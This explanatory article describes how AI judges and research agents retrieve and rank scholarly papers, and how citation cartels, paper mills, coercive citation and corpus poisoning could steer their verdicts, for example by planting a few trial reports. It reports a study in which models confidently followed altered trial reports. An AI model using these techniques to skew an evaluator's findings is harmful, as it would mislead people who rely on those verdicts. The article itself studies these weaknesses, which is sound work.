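# Coordinated manipulation of the literature an AI evaluator retrieves

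## How an AI evaluator finds and weighs papers

An AI evaluator is an AI system that retrieves literature to judge a claim, a paper or an answer. Some are AI judges, which return a short verdict such as "true" or "false". Others are AI reviewers, which assess manuscripts, or research agents, which plan their own searches, read sources over several rounds and write a report with citations. All of them depend on documents that other people wrote. For decades, some authors, editors and journals have tampered with the scholarly record to make their work look more important than it is. That tampering, along with newer kinds aimed at machines, can now affect AI evaluators' conclusions.

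Medicine has taken up AI judges quickly. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies of them, 36 of which date from 2025 or 2026. Suppose a health insurer asks an AI judge whether a new drug lowers blood pressure more than a placebo does. The judge runs a search, reads a handful of papers and answers yes or no. Somebody with a stake in a "yes" usually can't alter the judge, but may be able to influence what it reads, since almost anyone can write a paper, cite one or post one online.

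Manipulating the literature resembles two other attacks. In prompt injection, someone hides commands in a document for the model to obey, whereas a manipulated literature contains only what appears to be evidence. Tampering with training data changes the model before anyone asks it a question, while manipulating the literature changes only what the model finds.

### Why evaluators look things up

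A language model can judge a claim from what it learned in training, but that knowledge ends at a cutoff date and is thin on rare subjects, and a model that lacks the relevant fact may still give a confident verdict. The usual remedy is web search. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured how much it helps. Two language models answered 2,000 questions from each of four public question sets, and four judge models ruled each answer true or false, once from memory and once with the title, text snippet and web address of the top three search results. Search improved accuracy in all 32 combinations of answering model, judge and question set, by between 3 and 44 percentage points, and raised the average from about 64% to about 77%. The largest gain, from 44% to 88%, was for one judge on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects.

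These judges were small (4 to 14 billion parameters), and a frontier model has memorized far more, so the gain is probably smaller for the best judges of late 2026. But the questions tested general knowledge, and a new drug is a harder case. If its trials came out after the judge's training ended, the judge's only information about them comes from the search.

### From the question to a ranked list

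The judge first turns the insurer's question into search queries. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) explains that Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), writes two queries. Asta runs a set of keywords against about 108 million abstracts, and a query for matching by meaning against short extracts from over 12 million full papers.

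Those abstracts and extracts make up Asta's retrieval corpus, the collection of documents from which an AI system fetches evidence. For a judge with a web search tool, the retrieval corpus is the open web. The corpus is the first place where an outsider can affect the verdict. A trial report can count for or against the drug only if it is in the corpus, and a false report can count too if someone puts it there, which is called corpus poisoning. The corpus also changes over time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after about three months and compared the old and new top three results. Of all the pages that appeared in either list, 47% appeared in both for one question set and 40% for another. The judges' error rates barely changed, which suggests that the new pages were about as good as the old ones, but nobody was deliberately adding pages in that experiment.

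Search engines score each document against the query. BM25, a long-established method, scores a passage higher the more often it contains the query's terms. Each repetition adds less than the last, and terms that are rare in the corpus count for more. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that BM25's weakness is its reliance on matching vocabulary. A search for "high blood pressure" can miss a paper that only uses the word "hypertension".

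Embedding search avoids this problem. A neural network converts the query and every passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The engine returns the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. Many systems combine the two methods. Asta takes a weighted sum of the scores. Reciprocal rank fusion, another common approach, uses only each document's position in the rankings. A document gets 1/(60 + r) for each ranking in which it appears, where r is its position and 60 is a customary constant, and the engine sorts documents by their totals. A trial report that is first in the keyword ranking and absent from the embedding ranking gets 1/61, or about 0.016. A report at position 20 in both gets 2/80, or 0.025, and therefore ranks higher.

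All of these scores measure how closely a text resembles the question, not whether the trial took place. Anyone who can roughly guess the question can therefore influence the ranking by writing a text that resembles it.

Reranking then narrows the list. A well-documented example is *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), which has since appeared in *Nature* (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026). OpenScholar splits 45 million open-access papers into 234 million blocks of about 250 words and fetches the 100 blocks nearest to the query. It adds papers from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar, a scholarly index, and from a web search restricted to academic sites. A second neural network then reads the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. This is slower than comparing ready-made embeddings but more exact. Another language model produced the training labels for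 this network by rating passages for relevance from 1 to 5. Citation counts also carry some weight at this stage, and no paper may contribute more than three passages. The cap stops one long paper from crowding out the rest, but it doesn't limit how many papers can make the same claim.

Asta keeps only the 50 best passages out of a possible 276. When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked it ten questions about bibliometrics, its reports cited between 8 and 42 papers each. They asked the same questions again four days later and got noticeably different reference lists. Which papers Asta cites therefore depends partly on chance, and a manipulator has to account for that.

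### From paper to paper

Papers also cite one another, and these citations form a network called the citation graph. Each paper is a point, and each citation is an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one. A paper's citation count is the number of arrows pointing to it. Following the arrows forward from a paper leads to the older studies it drew on, and following them backward leads to the later papers that cite it. The graph is very large. *SciNet*, a dataset for testing research agents, takes its citation links from OpenAlex, an open index with records of 269 million papers.

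Asta's Paper Finder component makes heavy use of the graph. *AstaBench* (2025) says that a language model first rewrites the question in several ways, a search engine returns snippets for each version, and the program groups the snippets by paper. The model then grades each paper for relevance. For the most relevant papers, the program collects both the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, and the model grades those too. Next, the model writes new queries based on the relevant papers farthest from the original query, and the process repeats until the program has enough highly relevant papers or reaches a limit. The final ranking takes into account relevance, date and citation count.

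When a snippet from one paper mentions another paper, Paper Finder files the snippet under both. A sentence in a review about how well the blood-pressure drug did in a certain trial therefore counts as evidence that the trial report is relevant. Some papers enter the pool with no matching snippets of their own, only because matching snippets from other papers mention them.

*PaperScout* (Pan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets a small language model direct the search using two tools: Search, which runs a query, and Expand, which fetches the references of a paper it has already found. After each step the model receives a summary of the best papers so far and chooses what to do next. In training, it earned a reward at every step equal to the summed relevance scores of the best new papers, minus a penalty for repeating an earlier search or expansion. The reward did not account for whether a paper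 was reliable. On 50 real research questions, the trained agent found 69% of the relevant papers, compared with 30% for a plain Google search. *SciLENS* (2026) gives its agent more elaborate tools, which can list the papers that cite a given one, retrieve the network several citations deep around it, and find the shortest chain of citations between two papers.

Following references does seem to help, though even good agents miss many relevant papers. In the ScholarQuest tests, the best complete search agent had 31% of the relevant papers in its top 100 results, compared with 21% for a single search that combined keywords and embeddings. Pan and colleagues also gave several leading language models the same search tools on a smaller set of 100 questions hand-checked by researchers. GPT-5.6-Sol did best, finding 65% of the relevant papers, using 64 tool calls and going through roughly 1,100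 candidates per question. The verdict on the drug therefore rests on a sample of the literature, and someone who changes the make-up of that sample can change the verdict without removing any papers.

Authors write their own reference lists, so they can use them to influence which papers an agent finds. Each citation to a drug trial gives the agent another route to it, even if the citing paper didn't need the reference. Pan and colleagues also warn that an agent that expands citations within a plausible but mistaken group of papers may go further astray instead of recovering.

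Agents are also poor at recognising the attitude a citation expresses. On the tasks in *SciNet*, the best research agent scored 63% at finding papers that cite a given work, but no agent scored above 18% at finding papers that cite it with a particular attitude, such as approval. Those agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. This weakness hardly affects whether a paper gets into the pool, since an agent can find the trial through a critical citation as easily as through an approving one.

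### What looks authoritative

Papers reach an evaluator with signs of standing attached, among them the citation count and the name of the journal. Journals have a citation measure of their own, the impact factor. Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised it as an aid to choosing journals for the Science Citation Index, and universities and funders later adopted it as a mark of quality. The official definition is in Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026). For the year 2025 it reads, in plain words:

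Impact factor = (citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (number of articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024)

The impact factor's numerator includes citations to editorials and letters, but its denominator leaves those items out. For a journal with N articles and reviews, k more citations raise the impact factor by k/N, so extra citations move a small journal's figure far more than a large one's. In the guide's examples, a journal with 10 citable items and 10 citations falls from 1.0 to 0.8 when Clarivate removes two citations to or from retracted papers, while a journal with 1,015 citable items and 4,810 citations loses four and stays at 4.7. Clarivate has made this deduction since its 2025 edition and still counts the retracted papers in the denominator, so they can now lower a journal's impact factor. But the deduction comes only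 after somebody has retracted the paper, which can take years.

A journal's impact factor is a weak guide to any one paper in it, because a few heavily cited articles can account for much of the average. Still, an evaluator that receives a title and web address with each snippet has some indication of where the work appeared, and the paper's citation count may already have raised its search ranking. Anyone who can raise impact factors or citation counts can make a weak trial look established.

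### Reading and the verdict

The chosen passages go into the judge's prompt next to the question. The judges that Badshah and colleagues tested had instructions to rule for an answer if the search results supported it, to rule against it if the results contradicted it, and to use their own judgment only if the results were inconclusive. OpenScholar, which writes longer answers, drafts a reply, lists up to three improvements, searches again where something is missing, and finally checks that each scientific claim has a citation to a retrieved passage. This last check covers only whether a claim has support, so a false claim passes if a false paper supports it.

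Language models' verdicts follow the papers they are given even when the papers are absurd. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions much like the insurer's, taken from Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of the trials on a treatment. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment compared with the alternative, and the models answered with and without the trial reports. In 809 altered cases, the researchers replaced the treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. Without the reports, the models were more inclined to answer "uncertain" about such treatments. With the reports, they largely gave the verdict that the original trials supported, and did so confidently. A prompt urging scepticism helped a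 little. Even then, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher on average for the altered treatments than for the real ones, and large models did no better than small ones.

This experiment favoured the altered trials, because they did not have to pass a ranking step or compete with genuine papers, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier. However, a planted trial of a plausible drug gives a judge far less reason for suspicion than a trial of mustard gas. Manipulation would also not take many papers. The Cochrane experts relied on about two trials per question on average, and on three or fewer for 86% of the questions. For the blood-pressure drug, one or two planted reports could match the number of genuine ones.

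## Citation cartels and paper mills

The people with the most practice at manipulating the literature are researchers and editors who want promotions, grants and higher rankings. They are usually trying to impress hiring committees, not AI evaluators. Some work through citation cartels, groups of authors or journals that try to raise their standing by citing one another far more than their subject explains. Others buy from paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fabricated or low-quality papers and authorships.

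### How a cartel works

Suppose six heart researchers agree to cite one another. Each publishes five papers a year, and every paper cites each of the other five members twice. Each member then receives 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 extra citations a year. The ten added references in each paper are hard to notice in a list of 60, and a check for self-citation misses them because nobody has cited their own work.

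The members' citation counts rise, and usually their h-indexes too. An author's h-index is the largest number h for which the author has h papers with at least h citations each. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) lists the h-index with impact factors, university rankings and prizes among the potentially misleading measures that institutions increasingly use to judge research. The six therefore gain an advantage over honest competitors when they apply for jobs and grants, and their universities may climb in rankings that count citations.

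Writers usually trace the term "citation cartel" to Georg Franck's 1999 *Science* essay, *Scientific Communication: A Vanity Fair?* Franck described science as an economy in which researchers work for attention and give it to one another through citations, and warned that journals and editors could form cartels to exploit this system.

In a cartel of journals, the editors agree to raise impact factors, so the citations have to go to papers from the previous two years. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2021) attributes this to competition in academic publishing, which rewards editors for a higher impact factor. Most editors respond by publishing more selectively, but some arrange for citations instead. The result is citation stacking, unusually heavy citation between two or more journals that distorts an impact factor.

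The first such case to attract wide notice involved four biomedical journals. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, reported on them in 2012 (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2016). The method can take as little as one article. *Citation Cartels*, a guide from Enago, a company that sells editing services, describes a review in *Medical Science Monitor* with 490 references. Of these, 445 were to articles that *Cell Transplantation* had published in 2008 and 2009, the two years used to calculate its 2010 impact factor. For a journal with 300 citable items in that period, 445 citations would add almost 1.5 to the impact factor. Three of the review's four authors sat on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*.

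Citations in a cartel don't have to go both ways. In 2016 Thomson Reuters, which then calculated impact factors, suspended *Applied Clinical Informatics* for distorting the impact factor of another journal, *Methods of Information in Medicine*. The same company published both, so it could gain even if the journal that supplied the citations did not. Enago also describes two Bosnian journals that cited each other, *HealthMed* and *Technics Technologies Education Management*. A 2013 Serbian study concluded that their citations came largely from each other and from themselves.

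The Scholarly Kitchen points out that citation cartels are harder to spot than self-citation. Excessive self-citation shows up in a journal's own reference lists, but a cartel's citations come from other journals, so they can look like legitimate citations.

### Mathematicians and special issues

The best-known case among authors comes from mathematics. Mathematicians tend to write short reference lists, and their papers gather citations slowly, so a few dozen extra citations can make a paper one of the most cited in the field. *Unmasking and Combating Publishing Malpractices 2*, from the University of Hong Kong (HKU), summarises a 2024 report on the field by Michele Catanzaro in *Science*. Citations to the top papers often came from other authors at the same institution, and the citing papers were often in predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and check little or nothing. Such journals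 suit a cartel because reviewers at a stricter journal might question the references.

Clarivate, which took over the impact factor from Thomson Reuters, left all of mathematics out of its November 2023 list of highly cited researchers. This protected the list, but honest mathematicians lost their places on it. Clarivate also excluded more than 1,000 individual researchers that month over fears of citation gaming and implausibly high output, according to a news article on New York University's website.

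Special issues can also be used to manipulate citations. They are themed collections within a journal, and guest editors from outside the journal often choose the papers. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, describes a case in which special issues at several journals appeared to serve a group of researchers at three universities. Every article in them devoted a high proportion of its references to those researchers, as high as 100% in many articles. If the group could influence which papers were accepted, it would have had little need to write the citing papers itself, but COPE does not say who controlled the issues.

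### Cartels and small fields

Suppose only eight teams in the world study a rare inherited heart condition. They cite one another in almost every paper because hardly anyone else has published on it. They form a dense cluster in the citation graph with few links to the outside, much as a cartel does.

A high rate of mutual citation therefore isn't enough to identify a cartel. Kojaku and colleagues compare the citations between journals with the number expected from the journals' size and field, and look for groups that far exceed it. A reader can also check whether the references are relevant. The eight teams cite each other's patient data because they use the data, while a cartel's references often have little to do with the sentence that cites them. Timing can help too, because researchers in a small field have reason to cite a good paper from ten years ago, but a journal cartel gains nothing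 from doing so.

None of these signs proves intent. The citation graph shows that one paper cites another, but not why. Colleagues at one university may cite each other because they hear each other's seminars, and an author may add a reference as a courtesy without any agreement. Even a review that cites hundreds of papers from one journal could be an honest study of what that journal has published. The Scholarly Kitchen captioned its figure of the *Applied Clinical Informatics* case with the question of whether it shows a cartel or a valid study. To prove a deal, an investigator needs evidence from outside the graph, such as an email, a payment or a confession.

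Publishers are reluctant to use the word "cartel", and careful journalists hedge too. *Uncovering a “citation ring”* (Fisch, 2026), which covers a ring of researchers reported by the blog Retraction Watch, keeps the phrase in quotation marks and presents the discovery as the blog's claim. Intent matters a great deal when deciding whether to punish someone, but a search engine adds fifty unneeded citations to a paper's count whether they came from friends or conspirators.

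### Papers for sale

Cartels need members who publish, and people who can't or won't do the research can buy a paper. Anna Abalkina, a social scientist at the Free University of Berlin who studies paper mills, told Zimmer (2025) of *The New York Times* that researchers pay hundreds to thousands of dollars to put their names on papers they didn't work on. Some mills write the manuscripts themselves, and others buy them from dishonest scientists.

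*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026) cites estimates that more than 400,000 suspected paper mill articles have appeared over the past 20 years and that mills earn tens of millions of dollars a year. To write at that scale, mills have probably relied on templates, ready-made sentences in which only the technical terms change. They also reuse or alter images and invent data. Some use software to reword copied text to get past plagiarism checks. In one of Zimmer's examples, this turned "false positive" into "bogus upside".

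A mill also has to get its papers published. Richardson and colleagues looked for signs of help from inside journals, starting with *PLOS ONE*, a very large open-access journal that names the editor who handled each paper. They had records for 276,956 articles and 18,329 editors. They flagged editors who had handled significantly more later-retracted papers than expected by chance, given the journal's retraction rate in each year. They did the same for papers with comments on PubPeer, where readers mostly report problems, and also looked at whose submissions the flagged editors handled.

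They found 45 editors this way, 0.25% of the total. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones, or about 212 of 702. At the journal's average retraction rate, they would have handled about nine. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted.

This concentration is partly a result of the method, which flags editors who have many retracted papers. A journal that investigates one editor may also retract that editor's papers all at once. But these effects don't easily explain why a group of the flagged editors, who served between 2020 and 2023 and worked in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. *PLOS ONE* has since retracted more than half of the papers the group accepted, with nearly identical notices citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

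As a second line of evidence, the researchers linked 2,213 articles that readers had caught sharing images with one another. The articles fell into groups, each concentrated in a few years and a few publishers. Luís Amaral, who co-wrote the study, told Zimmer that mills most likely keep banks of images, use them to make batches of papers, and place each batch with cooperative editors. Journals had retracted only 34% of these articles, although an image that appears in two supposedly separate experiments means that at least one report is wrong.

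Mills and their brokers also adapt when indexes remove the journals they use. Richardson and colleagues followed the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), a business that advertises journals where it can guarantee publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a large commercial index, later dropped a third of the journals it indexed from ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. ARDA replaced the dropped journals with new ones. The quality of these journals was low; one devoted to HIV care published an article on roasting hazelnuts. On his own website, Richardson (2025) estimates that fewer than 10% of mill papers will ever be in a journal that an index removes.

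The study's most quoted result is that the number of suspected mill papers has been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers and every 15 years for all papers. At those rates, suspected mill papers quadruple in three years while the whole literature grows by about 15%.

The mill figures count only papers that somebody has caught, so they depend on how hard people look. The true growth is slower than it appears if more people have been looking, but faster if recent fakes take years to come to light. The total is almost certainly too low. According to Zimmer, Amaral's team estimated that there may be 100 times as many mill papers as it had identified. That estimate comes from a statistical model of how suspicious papers surface, and nobody can check it directly.

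### Citations as part of the deal

Paper mills can insert citations into the papers they sell, as Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist at Grenoble Alpes University, points out in the article on New York University's website. Because a mill decides what goes into its papers' reference lists, it can supply these citations at almost no extra cost. It can use them to reward earlier customers, whose papers then look more successful, or to win over editors.

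*Fake publications in biomedical science* describes an offer that a paper mill in Guangzhou, China, emailed in 2022 to the study's first author, who edits a biomedical journal. The company offered to raise the journal's impact factor by citing it in the company's own articles if the editor helped its papers through more quickly. For each published article, it would also pay $1,000 multiplied by the journal's impact factor, or $2,360 for a journal with an impact factor of 2.36. The company's citations would therefore raise both the journal's impact factor and the editor's payment. The editor kept corresponding with the company to gather evidence and recorded a video meeting in which it explained its business.

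One email shows that a mill offered citations, but it doesn't show that mills in general deliver them. The best evidence on whether they do is a study by Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in October 2026. The team ran 33,159 articles from high-impact cancer journals through a text classifier trained to recognise the wording of retracted mill papers, then compared the flagged papers' citations with those of the rest.

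The program flagged about 4,000 papers. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), a news agency report, gives the main results. Within one to three years of publication, the flagged papers had received 50 to 100% more citations than the others, yet they had fewer readers and were opened less often online. Most of the papers they cited were also flagged, as were most of the papers that cited them.

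*论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (Xu 许, 2026), an article in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, describes the preprint version in more detail. The screened papers came from 20 journals in molecular oncology, the study of cancer at the level of genes and molecules, and dated from 2012 to 2023. The program flagged 4,085 of them, or 12.3%, and found at least one in every journal except *Nature Cancer*. Barnett said this contradicted the assumption that mill papers appear only in journals with low impact factors. The flagged papers' citation lead was largest in the first few years and then shrank. A mill that wanted to raise a journal's impact factor would time its citations that way, but a brief surge of interest in a topic could produce the same pattern.

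According to Xu, 57% of the citations to *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental and Clinical Cancer Research* came from flagged papers, and mill articles may have inflated the second journal's two-year citation rate by 10 to 21% a year. The study's team devised this rate as a stand-in for the impact factor. The two figures can't describe the same set of citations, because losing 57% of its citations would cut a journal's rate by more than half. The 57% may cover only citations from within the sample. An increase of 10 to 21% is roughly what would result if a tenth to a fifth of a journal's papers had twice as many citations as the rest.

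The strength of the study's evidence for manipulation depends on the classifier. Adam Day, who founded the data company Clear Skies, told the newspaper that earlier work had found the program flagging some genuine papers, and that nobody yet knew whether this had affected the results. Barnett accepted that the 4,085 probably included genuine research, but said the sample was large enough for the overall trends to stand. His answer works for random errors, but less well if the program tends to flag one kind of honest paper. Papers with similar wording are often on the same topic, and papers on the same topic cite one another anyway, so some of the citation between flagged papers would occur even without mills.

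The readership figures are harder to explain this way, because a fashionable topic should bring a paper more readers as well as more citations, and the flagged papers had more citations but fewer readers. Careless authors who cite papers they haven't opened could produce the same pattern without a deal, but a mill that fills reference lists to order seems the simpler explanation. QUT's own announcement, *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026), calls the manipulation "likely". Both journals with the 57% figure belong to BioMed Central, part of Springer Nature. Its publishing director, Selene Carey, told the newspaper that the company was reviewing the findings and would act where appropriate, and declined to discuss the journals' impact factors in the meantime.

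*Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* also found problems in one of these journals, without using a text classifier. It checked the short genetic sequences that cancer researchers use to detect a gene or switch it off. If a sequence doesn't match the gene that a paper names, the experiment can't have tested what the paper reports. The study found such errors in 91 papers in *Molecular Cancer*. According to Google Scholar, those papers had 7,932 citations, an average of 87 each, and 33 had at least 100. Papers with a basic flaw can therefore appear in a prominent journal and become highly cited, though the errors don't show that mills wrote these papers, because honest teams make this mistake too.

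Documents from outside the mills also cite mill papers. *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed nearly 2,000 publications from a network that sold authorships, which investigators had identified in August 2022. Policy documents cited 57 of them, patents cited 480, and clinical guidelines cited 12. Of the 278 authors McIntosh traced, more than 90% kept publishing after 2022, and 23% had links to a research grant.

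## Coercive citation by editors and reviewers

Coercive citation is a demand by an editor or reviewer that authors add citations their paper does not need. Editors and reviewers can get these citations because they help decide whether the paper is published. Unlike members of a citation cartel or customers of a paper mill, the authors have not agreed to take part in a scheme. Most of the papers that carry these citations report real research, so removing fake papers from the literature would leave most of the citations in place.

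### What an editor gains

Suppose a young heart researcher has spent two years on a study, and a journal is close to accepting it. The editor asks for a few more references to the journal's recent articles. Adding them takes ten minutes and refusing could mean starting again at another journal, so the researcher adds them without the editor having to make a threat.

If a journal publishes N papers a year and each paper adds m references to the journal's articles from the previous two years, the journal gains mN citations. The impact factor's denominator is about 2N, so the impact factor rises by about m/2. Two extra references per paper therefore add about one point, whatever the journal's size.

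In *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, Fong and Wilhite (2017) expect editors to coerce junior researchers, who need publications to get tenure and are less likely to complain. They also expect editors to target papers with few authors, which is safer because fewer people learn of the demand. They expect coercion to spread within a discipline, since a journal that does nothing falls in the rankings when a rival climbs.

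### The 2012 survey

The best-known figures come from an earlier survey by the same two researchers, Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong, published in *Science* in 2012. They asked researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business about the previous five years and received 6,672 responses. They defined coercion narrowly. As Heneberg (2016) explains in *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking*, a request counted only if it didn't say the manuscript lacked references, didn't point to any particular articles, authors or body of work, and directed the author only to the editor's own journal.

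According to The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations*, 40% of the respondents, all of them US academics, knew of coercive citation, and one in five had experienced it. Heneberg reports that only 11% of people who received a request avoided adding citations, although 28% of the requests were for five or more. Assistant professors were 5.5 percentage points more likely to comply than higher-ranking professors. Yet 86% of respondents thought the practice was inappropriate, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Journal Editors Coerce Authors to Self-Cite* (2012).

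The one-in-five figure is a share of respondents rather than papers. Respondents reported on 45,955 accepted papers, about seven each. If each coerced author received only one demand, about 1,330 papers were affected, or 3% of the total. The share is higher if some authors received several.

The survey also relied on memory. The Scholarly Kitchen warned that respondents might have misread a request or confused two journals with similar titles. One of the blog's readers counted about 134 journals in the survey's list of offenders and found that 52 were each named by only one respondent. A single accusation is weak evidence against a journal, but misreadings and mix-ups don't easily explain why scores of authors independently named the same few journals.

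The researchers' follow-up survey covered 18 disciplines, including medicine, science and engineering. They sent it to more than 110,000 scholars and received over 12,000 responses, a rate of about 11%. *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, a study of citation bias among reviewers, reports that 14.1% had experienced coercion by editors. Because the response rate was low, this figure could be too high if scholars with a grievance were more likely to reply.

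In the 2012 survey, higher-ranking journals were more likely to coerce citations. Fong and Wilhite later gave two good reasons to expect the opposite: a top journal needs many more citations to climb one place, and it has a more valuable reputation to lose. Coercion may have helped some high-ranking journals reach their rank.

Wilhite told The Scholarly Kitchen that the responses contained no evidence of citation cartels, and that self-citation would be much easier to coordinate. An editor who wants citations from other journals has to persuade their editors, but can ask for self-citations in an ordinary decision letter. Editors who did this risked getting caught, because Thomson Reuters monitored self-citation and could drop a journal with too much of it.

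### The International Journal of Surgery

An editor can also write the demand for citations into a journal's rules. Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (March 12, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a case. Riaz Agha, a plastic surgeon in London, founded the *International Journal of Surgery* (IJS) in 2003 and built a group of journals around it. The Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer bought the group in 2022, and Agha still edited six of its journals in 2026.

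Agha and colleagues had also written reporting guidelines, which list the information a paper should contain. SCARE covers reports of single surgical cases, PROCESS covers series of cases, and STROCSS covers cohort studies, which follow groups of patients. The journals instructed authors to name and cite the relevant guideline. When a researcher in Indonesia submitted a case report to one of the sister journals in 2022, Agha replied that it should cite his guideline paper in IJS, and the researcher added the reference.

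Authors mostly followed the instructions. In 2024, 1,509 of 1,568 papers (96%) in the *International Journal of Surgery Case Reports* cited Agha's work, as did 573 of 1,207 (47%) in *Annals of Medicine and Surgery*. Agha's group also updated the guidelines every two years, so an edition was nearly always recent enough to count towards the impact factor.

Lokman Meho, a bibliometrician at the American University of Beirut, worked out the effect for 2022, when IJS had an impact factor of 15.3. Three guideline papers, SCARE 2020, PROCESS 2020 and STROCSS 2021, received 1,185 citations that year and accounted for 3.4 points. These figures imply the size of the journal:

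Citable items in 2020 and 2021 = 1,185 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 349

Citations counted in 2022 = 15.3 × 349 ≈ 5,340

Impact factor without the three papers' citations = (5,340 − 1,185) ÷ 349 ≈ 11.9

Three of about 349 papers, fewer than 1%, therefore accounted for 22% of the citations. They raised IJS's impact factor close to that of the top-ranked surgery journal, *JAMA Surgery*, which was 16.9. A rule that each paper must cite one recent article in its own journal would add only about half a point to the impact factor. The effect here was much larger because IJS had sister journals that published far more papers than it did. Two of them published 2,775 papers in 2024 alone.

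Some authors would have cited the guidelines anyway, so the rule accounts for only part of the 3.4 points. But that figure covers only three papers. It omits citations to guidelines by other groups that IJS also published, and Agha asked authors to cite the IJS version even where other journals had published the same text. Two COVID-19 reviews by Agha and colleagues added about five points, more than the three guidelines did, and Retraction Watch does not report that anyone had to cite them. Without these five papers, the impact factor would have been 6.9.

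A higher impact factor attracts authors and lets a publisher charge more. IJS charged $3,900 to publish a research article, almost twice the fee at *Annals of Medicine and Surgery*. Agha's own citation record also benefited, both before and after the sale. In 2024 Agha launched another publisher, Premier Science, and moved the guidelines there. SCARE 2025 soon had more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar, almost all from the journals Agha had sold. Agha did not respond to Retraction Watch's requests for comment.

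### Do guidelines deserve the citations?

Authors who follow a guideline have an honest reason to cite it, because readers can then see what standard the report is meant to meet. Mario Malički, who helps run a Stanford programme on research rigour, told Retraction Watch that reporting guidelines are among the most cited papers in many disciplines. He supported broad requirements to cite them and noted that rankings could easily exclude these citations. Wolters Kluwer said its journals had asked authors to cite every guideline they used, whoever had written it.

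Meho replied that guidelines often deserve citation, but that a rule becomes a problem when it applies regardless of relevance. Malički also thought it very likely that some journals gain prestige this way. The IJS rule doesn't fit Wilhite and Fong's definition of coercion, since it named particular papers, gave a reason and appeared openly in the instructions. It is objectionable mainly because the editor who imposed it had written the papers, edited the journal that published them and, until 2022, owned the company. Authors could have named the guideline in their methods section without formally citing it, and readers would have learned just as much.

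### What happened after the investigation

On March 19, 2026, a week after the investigation appeared, Clarivate put IJS and five sister journals on hold in its Web of Science index. Clarivate said it was concerned about the quality of the journals' content but declined to give Retraction Watch details, so the hold doesn't establish that it objected to the citations. John Loadsman, an anaesthesiologist and journal editor in Sydney, had separately reported what he called "blatant absurdities" in more than a dozen papers in the case-report journal.

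In April, Wolters Kluwer dropped the citation requirement from IJS's instructions and said it was reviewing the other journals' policies. But authors still had to follow specified guidelines, and some of Agha's guidelines include citation requirements. The publisher said it was working to remove such contradictions. Meho called the change a step in the right direction but warned that the old requirement's effect on impact factors would not reverse quickly, and that strong editorial guidance can influence citations even without a formal rule.

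When Clarivate puts a journal on hold, it stops indexing new papers while it re-evaluates the journal. Clarivate's *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection* describes a hold as neutral, though about 85% of the journals held so far have lost their place in the index. Clarivate usually removes older papers only in the most serious cases, so a delisted journal's past citations can remain. The average hold lasts about six weeks, or longer if the publisher is making corrections. Wolters Kluwer said it was working with Clarivate on improvements. Retraction Watch had reported no decision by November 25, 2026, eight months after the hold began.

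### Reviewers who want to be cited

Reviewers have less power than editors, but most authors try to satisfy them. A 2024 article cited 13 references with a note that they were completely irrelevant and were included only because the reviewers had strongly requested them. Barnett and Rodgers (2025) quote the note in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* and call it a rare public example. In surveys, the share of authors reporting such pressure from reviewers ranges from 7% to about two-thirds, depending on whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

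Reviewers often have good reason to suggest their own papers, because editors choose reviewers who have worked on the subject. *Journal policies and editors’ opinions on peer review* (Hamilton, Fraser and colleagues, 2020) found that fewer than 5% of surveyed editors objected to such suggestions. To identify coercion, a researcher has to show that the reviewer's verdict depends on whether the author adds the citation.

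Barnett and Rodgers collected 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish every version of an article along with the signed reviews. They compared reviewers who had judged the same version of the same article, so the article's quality can't explain why one approved and another did not. On first versions, reviewers whose work the article cited were no more likely to approve it. By the later versions, the authors knew who the reviewers were and had seen their requests. On those versions, reviewers whose work was cited had an estimated 60% chance of approving, compared with 48% for reviewers whose work was not cited.

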